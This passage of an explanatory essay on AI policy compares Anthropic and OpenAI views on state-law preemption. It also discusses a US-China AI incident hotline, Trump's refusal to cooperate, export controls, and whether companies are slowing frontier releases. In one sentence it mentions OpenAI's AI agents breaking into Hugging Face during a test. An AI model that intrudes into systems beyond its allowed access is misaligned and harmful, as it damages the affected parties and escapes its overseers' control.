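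Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what should happen to state laws. In the November essay, Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to be stricter in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the law. OpenAI supports overriding state laws that cover the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. This need not be an attempt to weaken regulation if the federal rule is at least as strict, since one national rule would be easier to follow than several.

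### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China agreed on very little. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei, whose third step was international coordination, praised this in a footnote to the November essay.

If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick explanation over a hotline could stop them from retaliating. But a hotline wouldn't limit what either country builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and continued the nuclear arms race for decades.

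Trump rejected anything more ambitious. Just after the visit, he refused to work with China on AI, and he had not changed his position by the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, where Xi asked for cooperation on security risks.

The arms-race view predicts this combination fairly well. Both governments accepted a measure that makes them safer without changing who is ahead, and America, the leader, refused measures that might help China. If the contest were only about adoption, sharing methods for controlling AI would do America little harm, because a safer Chinese hospital system does not make an American one worse.

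But the refusal might reflect Trump's politics more than the nature of the technology. He faced congressional elections in November and had called warnings about AI a hoax. It is also hard to check whether a rival government is keeping a promise about software, as Amodei acknowledges, so even a president who valued cooperation could have doubted that China would comply.

Amodei's position shows how difficult the bargain would be. He wants China to coordinate on safety while America tightens export controls, and according to Mowshowitz he supports three bills that would tighten them. The controls give America more room to slow down, but they could also lead China to see pacing as an agreement to stay in second place. China might be more willing to sign an agreement that included access to chips, but that is the concession American officials are least willing to make.

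### Whether application firms behave differently

If value lies in applications, a company that earns its money from them should care less about having the best model and worry less about a slowdown, because it can buy or download whichever model suits it. Microsoft fits this prediction. It sells business software with AI in it, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported Amodei's September essay. Huang's dissent also fits, because slower progress at the frontier could mean fewer sales of Nvidia's chips.

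The developers fit this pattern less well. Anthropic, which gets most of its revenue from businesses that pay by usage, announced the most specific delays. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising on its own products, released four models in the seven weeks after the White House accord, even though Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also supported the essay. On this evidence, the companies that depend most on selling models have been at least as willing to slow down as one that doesn't.

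These are only a handful of companies, and they differ in other ways. Google makes its own AI chips, so computing power may limit its releases less. It also has to defend its search business against chatbots, which gives it a reason to hurry besides selling access to models. Anthropic's founders have worried about AI safety since before they started the company. Google could also release many models while slowing the training of more capable ones, so its release schedule is not clear evidence that it ignored the call for pacing.

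Firms that only build applications are even harder to compare, because they have no frontier training to pause. They influence the pace mainly as customers. If a firm waited for independent safety tests before switching to a new model, the developer would profit less from rushing. But Anthropic's customers have moved to its new models within months, so many application firms are probably adding to the pressure for speed, even if they would earn just as much in a slower race.
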